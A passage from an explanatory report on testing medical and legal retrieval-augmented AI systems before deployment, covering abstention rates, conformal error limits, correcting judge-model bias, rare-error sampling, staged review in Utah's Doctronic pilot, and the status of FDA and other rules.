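Guessing rates vary widely between leading models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of only 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Models can also improve quickly. On an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September.

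A model with a high guessing rate can still make few errors. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 67, so it must have got about 12% of the questions wrong. It therefore guessed on about 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right.

A hypothetical model that got 50% of questions right and guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would give only 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, but 29 fewer right ones than Claude. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did about three times as much harm as a right answer did good. The test measures recall, so the same models might guess less often when given good documents.

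A model does not have to be large to decline to answer when it lacks knowledge. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with "NA" allowed as an answer. Overall, 34% of the responses claimed some knowledge of the species. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for the larger GPT-5, and 92% for a small Llama model.

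Judge models seldom abstain either. In the German medical study described earlier, Philipp and colleagues let both physicians and judge models decline to mark an answer. Physicians did so more often on questions they considered difficult. Seven of the nine judge models declined at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest never did. If a hospital relies on such a model to refer hard cases to a doctor, it may refer very few.

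### When the right authority is missing

A search usually returns something, even when the right document is missing. Demir tested what models do in that situation, using CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from US court opinions. In each passage, a court cites a case and summarises its holding. The model receives the passage without the summary and has to pick it from five candidates. The other four come from other citations and have similar wording.

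Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 passages, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the sixth option was the right answer. A careful system should choose that option for these passages and leave a lawyer to find the authority.

The study compared six generative models with four decision models. A decision model uses a language model to choose between fixed options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026. The table shows seven of the ten models.

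| Model | Type | Correct on the original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
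| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the passages that had no right one. Jev had the lowest rate, at 30%, but it also abstained on more than a quarter of the passages that did have a right holding. Accuracy on the original test was a poor predictor of this error. Gemini and pplx-decider were nearly equal in accuracy, but pplx-decider was much more likely to choose a holding when none was right.

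A law firm can use a decision model's probabilities to decide how cautious the system should be. A generative model can state its confidence in words, but this may be misleading. In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding in 60% of the cases where no holding was right, with an average confidence of 91% in those choices. Making it abstain below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, but Demir notes that finding such a threshold requires labelled data.

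Decision models are not always well calibrated either. Demir cites tests in which their calibration changed with the wording of the question, and in which Jev remained confident without any relevant information.

### Requiring two models to agree

Demir then combined the two kinds of model. The system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and otherwise sent the passage to a person. Demir scored each arrangement with a simple formula:

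cost = (k × wrong citations) + needless reviews

Here k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. The table applies the formula to 100 passages.

| | Wrong citations | Needless reviews | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 18.4 + 3.0 = 21.4 | 184 + 3.0 = 187 |
| Gemini and pplx-decider agree | 9.4 | 12.7 | 9.4 + 12.7 = 22.1 | 94 + 12.7 = 106.7 |

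Requiring agreement halved the wrong citations and added about 1% to the price of running Gemini. Gemini alone is slightly better if a wrong citation and a needless review are equally bad, but requiring agreement is better once a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad. Most lawyers would surely put the ratio higher than that. Nobody has measured this ratio for legal research, and it probably differs between a first draft and an appeal brief.

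The formula leaves out some of the lawyer's work because it doesn't count passages that had no right answer, and somebody still has to find the missing authority for those. If they are included, a lawyer would have to handle at least a third of all passages when agreement is required, compared with just over a fifth with Gemini alone.

Demir's figures imply that when the number of wrong citations halved, the error rate among the holdings the system supplied fell only from about 24% to between 14% and 17%, because the system also supplied fewer holdings. That is still too high for anyone to use the holdings unchecked. When k is 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half the passages to a person and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less.

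These results may not carry over to a complete legal research system. The generative models were inexpensive, ran on low reasoning settings and could not search. The tests removed the right holding, but authority can also be missing because a case has been overruled or comes from the wrong jurisdiction. Agreement between two models is also less reassuring when they share the same mistakes.

Demir also tested whether a small model could become well calibrated without expert labels. Qwen3-8B, which a firm could run on its own computers, was trained to imitate Jev's probabilities. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 50 percentage points to 2.5, and its accuracy on the version with missing holdings rose from 43.6% to 63.8%, almost the same as Jev's. Training it on labelled correct answers instead of Jev's probabilities raised accuracy to 74.9%.

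### Testing whether the evidence is sufficient

A system can also abstain when it judges that the retrieved passages are insufficient to answer the question, much as the critic in SIM-RAG decides whether to search again. Joren and colleagues found that Gemma, an open model from Google, answered about 10% of questions wrongly when it had no passages and about 66% wrongly when it had insufficient ones, which is a good reason to test for sufficiency before answering. The insufficient passages seem to have made the model more willing to answer.

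Models often answer correctly even when the retrieved passages are insufficient, so a system that always abstained in those cases would lose many right answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's confidence to predict which answers were likely to be wrong. When the system abstained on the questions with the highest predicted risk of error, the share of its answers that were correct rose by 2–10%. This improvement is useful but modest, and fitting the predictor required questions with known answers.

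### Setting a limit on the error rate

A rule such as "answer only above 90% confidence" limits errors only if the confidence is calibrated. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that avoids this requirement by choosing the threshold from examples that experts have checked. A simple version for abstention works like this:

1. The hospital decides that the system may give wrong answers to at most 5% of questions.
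2. Experts check the system's answers to 99 questions of the kind it will receive.
3. The hospital lists the wrong answers by the system's score, from the highest down. Suppose the scores are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86 and so on.
4. It sets the threshold at the fifth score, 0.86. The system answers a new question only if its score is higher, and otherwise passes the question to a doctor.

The fifth score gives a limit of 5% because the new question brings the total to 100. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to be any of the 100. The system gives a wrong answer only if the new answer is wrong and ranks among the five highest-scoring wrong answers, which has a chance of at most 5 in 100.

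The score can be the model's confidence, a judge's grade or a measure of sufficiency, and it doesn't need to be accurate. If wrong answers often get high scores, the threshold rises and the system abstains more, but the limit on the error rate still holds.

The limit covers all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 40 of every 100 questions, 5 wrong answers would be 12.5% of the answers it gives. The limit is also an average. The hospital in the earlier example would have met it because it gave wrong answers to 5% of all questions, even though it gave wrong answers to 20% of those from Polish speakers.

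Researchers have also applied the method to parts of answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove an answer's least certain claims until the rest is likely to be entirely correct. They could guarantee this for 80–90% of answers while keeping most of the original text.

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to RAG in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*. Their method scores claims using information from the retrieval step. It kept up to 60% more of the good claims than methods that ignore retrieval, with the same guarantee. It can also set the limit separately for each subject area, which partly solves the problem with averages.

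*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to search results. The resulting filter guarantees that a chosen share of the relevant passages is kept, and it reduced the retrieved text by a factor of two to three. The guarantee covers only passages the search found, so it doesn't limit how many answers are wrong.

### When the limit stops holding

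All of these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the ones the experts checked. Suppose that 3 of every 100 questions put to a legal retrieval system concerned the rule in *Casey*, and that the system answered them correctly with high scores. When the Supreme Court overruled *Casey*, those answers would have become wrong, but their scores would not have changed. A system that had been answering 5% of questions wrongly would then have answered 8% wrongly.

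The same can happen when a hospital opens a kidney clinic, patients start asking harder questions, or a supplier replaces the model. The hospital then needs experts to check a new set of answers.

Stricter limits also require more checked answers. With 99, this method cannot guarantee an error rate below 1%. A limit of one in 1,000 requires at least 999. At an hour each, checking them would take a lawyer more than half a working year, but that is still a good use of expert time if the system will answer a million similar questions.

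A developer could save this time by having a judge model check the examples. But the guarantee would limit only the rate of answers the judge would mark as wrong, so it would not cover mistakes that the judge shares with the writing model.

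## What should be shown before such a system is deployed

Besides limiting how often a system answers wrongly, a hospital or law firm has to find out whether the whole system works with its own documents, staff and clients. The seven tests below begin with inexpensive ones on past cases and end with monitoring for as long as the system runs.

| Test | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the system with the same model without retrieval | Retrieval that makes a good model worse |
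| 2. Assess the search, the choice of passages and the answer separately | Right answers with poor evidence, and omissions |
| 3. Use a checker with a different model and different sources | Mistakes that the writing model and its judge share |
| 4. Control the sources | Overruled law, retracted papers, old guidelines and tampered documents |
| 5. Report results for each group of users | A good average that hides one badly served group |
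| 6. Run silently, then with full review, then with sampled review | Problems that appear only with real questions and real users |
| 7. Keep logs, report incidents and set conditions for withdrawal | Decline after release |

### Testing the parts of the system

In the first test, both versions should use the same settings and answer the kinds of questions users will ask. The strongest models in the medical study lost accuracy with conventional retrieval, so a hospital can't assume adding documents helps.

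Changing only the documents a system searches can turn a gain in accuracy into a loss. Kim and colleagues tested their improved pipeline with two Llama models, and it helped with every type of question only when it searched the full collection. When it searched only Wikipedia or only medical references, it lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases. A hospital that removed Wikipedia because it seemed unreliable could therefore make its answers worse, and would find out only by repeating the comparison.

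Results from another field are also a poor guide. Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *RAGalyst*, tested retrieval systems on documents about military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering, and found that no language model, embedding model or group of settings was best in all three. To save expert time, they had one model write questions from passages in the collection and another write the reference answers, then discarded pairs that scored badly with judge models. This method is useful for comparing settings, but every question comes from a passage already in the collection, so the test can't reveal that a document is missing or a case has been overruled.

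The second test measures how many of the essential facts remain at each stage of the system. In the medical study, the retrieved passages contained 40.7% of these facts, but the passages that GPT-4o cited contained 30.6%, and those that the smaller Llama model cited contained 22.1%. Better queries might recover facts that the search missed, but keeping the facts it found requires better selection from the retrieved passages. A law firm could run a similar test on 50 old research memos by counting how many of the lawyers' authorities the system finds, cites and describes correctly.

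In the third test, a hospital should run the checker on real errors that experts have found in the writing model's answers, as well as on planted ones, because the two models can make the same mistakes. A checker that catches most planted errors but few real ones probably shares the writing model's mistakes. The checker should also run its own search, or consult a citator or retraction database that the writing model did not use. Otherwise, even a very different model will check the answer against the same incomplete evidence.

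### Controlling the sources

Each document in the collection needs a date, a status, and a note of where or to whom it applies. A program can then compare the collection with a citator or a retraction database every night. Labelling an overruled case is usually better than deleting it, because a lawyer may need the old law for events that took place under it. A firm can test these controls by asking questions that should lead the search to known overruled cases and counting how often the system relies on them.

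Tampering is harder to detect, because a forged passage can look like any other. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Free RAG*, address this with METEORA, a system that gives reasons for the evidence it selects. Most search programs return a fixed number of passages with similarity scores, which tell a reviewer little about why each passage is there. METEORA works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the question and writes several rationales, which describe what useful evidence would contain. For a question about a merger agreement, one rationale might be to look for clauses that limit liability.
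2. The system selects the passage closest to each rationale. It also ranks all the passages by their similarity to the rationales as a whole and keeps those above the first sharp drop, so the number of passages varies with the question.
3. A verifier model compares each selected passage with the rationales, with well-established facts, and with the passages it has already accepted. It discards a passage only when it is more than 90% confident that something is wrong.

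The researchers trained the first model to prefer rationales that led to the right evidence, using questions for which people had already marked that evidence. On six sets of legal, financial and academic documents, METEORA found an average of 93% of the relevant evidence, compared with 82% for the best alternative when it selected the same number of passages. However, only about 19% of the passages METEORA selected for the writing model were relevant.

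Saxena and colleagues then inserted false text into the documents for 30% of the questions. METEORA's F1 score for detecting it ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, while a defence that looks for unusual wording scored between 0.06 and 0.15. If METEORA's precision and recall were equal, it missed about half to two thirds of the tampered passages. METEORA is clearly better than the other defence, but a hospital could not rely on it alone.

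METEORA's stronger result is that people can inspect the selection. When four annotators applied its written instructions to 100 examples, 86% of their judgments about whether the passage was a problem were correct. But the verifier is the same model that writes the rationales and the answers, so METEORA would not pass the third test. It also doesn't check whether a law or guideline is still in force, and the researchers warn that explanations may lead users to trust a system without checking it.

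Simpler measures can prevent some tampering. A hospital can allow only named staff to add documents and can store a digital fingerprint of each approved file, so that a program can detect any later change. Neither measure protects a system that searches the open web.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

Experts can't mark every answer these tests produce, but a judge model can, provided experts mark a random sample to measure the judge's bias.

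Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. Experts then mark a random 200 of them. The judge passed 91% of those 200, but the experts pass only 82%, so the judge was too generous by 9 percentage points. Subtracting this from its overall pass rate gives:

corrected pass rate = 90% − (91% − 82%) = 81%

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares with other corrections. It works whatever causes the judge's mistakes, but the sample has to be random. If the experts marked only answers that looked doubtful, they would measure the judge's bias on those answers instead of its overall bias.

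The estimate's precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree in either direction. Suppose that, among the 200 answers, the judge passed 22 that the experts failed and failed 4 that the experts passed. Chen and colleagues' formula then gives a margin of error of about 4.9 points, so the true pass rate probably lies between 76% and 86%. The experts' 200 marks alone would give a margin of 5.3 points, so the mediocre judge's 10,000 marks add very little in this example. If the judge had passed 18 bad answers and made no other mistakes, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

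The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older method, starts from measurements of how often the judge passes good answers and fails bad ones. In the example, it gives 79%, with a margin of error about twice as wide as that of prediction-powered inference. This is consistent with a proof by Chen and colleagues that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples.

Even small samples can be useful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides software for such corrections and demonstrates it on three models, using 80 answers from each and 25 human labels. A developer might use a sample of this size to choose between two versions of a system, but the margin of error would be too wide to establish that either version was safe.

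A correction that is right on average can also be wrong for one group of questions. If a judge is 6 points too generous on 90% of questions and 36 points too generous on the other 10%, its average bias is 9 points, and subtracting 9 leaves scores for the smaller group 27 points too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven judging can bias results, and its method can treat parts of the data separately.

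The fifth test therefore needs a random sample from each group. A hospital might choose groups by language, pregnancy and kidney disease, and a law firm by area of law. With 200 answers for each of five groups, experts would have to mark 1,000. Few researchers have tested medical judges in a similar way. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, only one assessed demographic fairness, and none tested whether a judge's marks stayed stable over time.

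### Ruling out rare but severe errors

An 81% pass rate doesn't show how severe the failures are. The other 19% of answers could contain only harmless errors, or a few could recommend a fatal dose. To show that severe errors occur below a given rate, experts have to check enough answers that they would probably find one if the rate were higher.

If experts check n random answers and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the system's severe error rate is below about 3 in n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent answers contain no severe errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain a severe error, experts need to check about 3,000 answers and find none. If they find one, they need to check about 4,700 in total.

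The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every severe error. If they miss half, the upper limit on the true rate after 3,000 apparently clean cases is about 1 in 500. A judge model can pick out suspicious answers for experts to read first. But even if the experts find nothing wrong with those, the rate could still be high, because the judge may not have flagged the dangerous ones.

| Purpose | Answers marked by experts | Result |
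|---|---|---|
| Train a judge to use a difficult marking scheme | 93 | Agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61% |
| Estimate the pass rate with a judge's help | 200 | A margin of about 5 points in the example |
| Estimate it for each of five groups | 1,000 | A similar margin for each group |
| Show that severe errors are rarer than 1 in 100 | 300, with no severe error | 95% confidence |
| Show that severe errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, with no severe error | 95% confidence |

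The figures in the first row come from Buckley and colleagues, whose 93 marked responses covered only two cases. Putting five marked examples in the model's instructions instead of training it was less reliable and lowered its agreement on another task from 76% to 67%. A few hundred expert marks can therefore help considerably in measuring and improving average quality, but they are too few for rare errors. At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 500 hours, which is a lot for a small clinic but modest for a product that thousands of people will use.

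### From silent running to sampled review

In the sixth test, the system receives live questions for the first time, but nobody acts on its answers. The FDA calls this "shadow deployment" in a discussion paper of August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Live cases are messier than past ones because patients misspell drug names and clients leave out the most important fact. Experts should answer the same questions without seeing the system's answers, which could influence them.

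Next, an expert reviews each of the system's answers before users receive it. This stage shows how users respond and which mistakes reviewers miss. The organisation should complete it before limiting review to a random sample and every case the system flags as doubtful.

The rule of three can help decide when a system should move to the next stage. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the prescription-renewal service, requires doctors to check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. If each patient had one renewal and the doctors found no severe errors, the severe error rate could still be as high as 1 in 83. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check renewals afterwards. If they still found no severe errors, the upper limit would fall to about 1 in 420. Whether that is low enough depends on the drugs, but it is still more than twice 1 in 1,000.

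Cutting review too early also slows the collection of better evidence. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. At that pace, doctors reviewing every recommended renewal would complete 3,000 reviews in about 16 months. Reviewing only 10% would take them more than 13 years, unless use of the service grew.

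Changing the system can require new evidence of its reliability. Doctors considered 31% of the system's clinical referrals "overly cautious", and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might be a sensible improvement, but the new version would approve requests that the old one referred to a doctor, and the old version's clean record would not cover those approvals.

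### Logs, incidents and withdrawal

For the seventh test, a useful log records the question, the searches, the passages, the grades and the final answer, along with the versions of the model and the document collection. If a journal retracts a drug trial, the hospital can then use the log to find every patient whose answer relied on that trial.

The hospital should also keep a private set of questions with agreed answers and test the system on it every week and after every update. These tests need little new expert time until the guidelines change. They can reveal a drop in quality when a supplier changes the model without notice. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA has also asked for advice on this problem.

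Conditions for withdrawing the system are best set before release, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. A hospital might suspend the system for one type of question after a single severe error, and suspend it entirely if the corrected pass rate fell below a fixed level. The hospital should also decide who can switch the system off and how patients will get help while it is off.

A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, since many users can't recognise a wrong answer. After about three months of the Utah pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In the same period, an outside team found potential vulnerabilities, which came to light only because the team deliberately tried to misuse the system. The state believes that safeguards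 make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### What is required and what is only recommended

No single body requires all seven tests. The FDA's discussion paper comes closest, since it covers tests before release, silent running, sampled review by clinicians, repeated testing and control of changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers must test the finished device, not just the underlying model.

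The proposals in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not binding, and the paper states that it "does not represent draft or final guidance". The public comment period closed in October 2026, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. There is also little practice to learn from, because no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

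| Rule or guidance | Status | Closest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Binding on software that counts as a device, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce it | Evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| FDA discussion paper | For discussion only | Most of tests 1, 6 and 7 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use | Risk management, logs and human oversight |
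| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Binding on one company | Staged review and monthly reports |
| US court rules on filings | Binding on whoever signs | A check of each citation |
| American Bar Association opinion on AI | Advisory | Checks that suit the tool and the task |
| Recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors | Voluntary, though many journals adopt them | Authors' review of text written with AI |

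The legal and research rules mostly concern the finished document. They make a lawyer or author responsible for a false citation, but they don't require the developer to show how often its system produces one. A law firm that wants such evidence has to demand it in the contract or run the tests itself.

A binding rule can also go unenforced. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

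### When the alternative is no expert at all

The most serious objection to these tests is that they delay help for people who have no doctor or lawyer. For these people, the system should be compared with the care or advice they would otherwise get. Utah's regulators made this argument when critics wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replies that this would hold the service to a standard that ordinary care often fails to meet. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval, using only the pharmacy's own records. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. Researchers have also estimated that going without prescribed medicine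 causes around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

The memorandum itself calls the comparison "not a complete defense". A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing test results also matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's drugs treat.

The office therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but patients could decline both. The office also proposed removing the heart drug flecainide from the service, having the system ask about bleeding before it renews certain blood thinners, and deleting the terms that limit Doctronic's liability for renewals.

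Whether such a service does more good than harm depends on who uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going without medicine would harm 20 of every 1,000 people who have no doctor, while unchecked renewals would harm 5, so the service is clearly better for them. Suppose also that a doctor's renewals would harm only 1 patient in 1,000. If 800 of every 1,000 users could have seen a doctor and the other 200 would have gone without medicine, an average of 4.8 people would have been harmed without the service, slightly fewer than the 5 harmed with it. The memorandum acknowledges that nobody yet knows what kind of patients choose to use the service.

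A tenant facing eviction might already be asking a free chatbot about deadlines, so a tested legal retrieval system could help even if it fell well short of a lawyer. A developer who makes this argument should compare its system with that chatbot on tenants' real questions.

The tests also need not delay help as much as the objection suggests. Most of the early tests use past cases, and during full review people receive expert-checked answers while clean cases accumulate. Where no reviewer is available, a developer could start with questions where mistakes are easy to reverse, and have experts follow up with a random sample of users.

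The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This seems reasonable for people with no other source of help, if the monitoring measures benefits as well as harm. Utah scheduled most of its measures of benefit for later phases, and after about three months it had only anecdotal evidence that the service helped. A regulator that accepts some harm from a service because the service prevents more harm than it causes should measure both the harm caused and the harm prevented from the first day.
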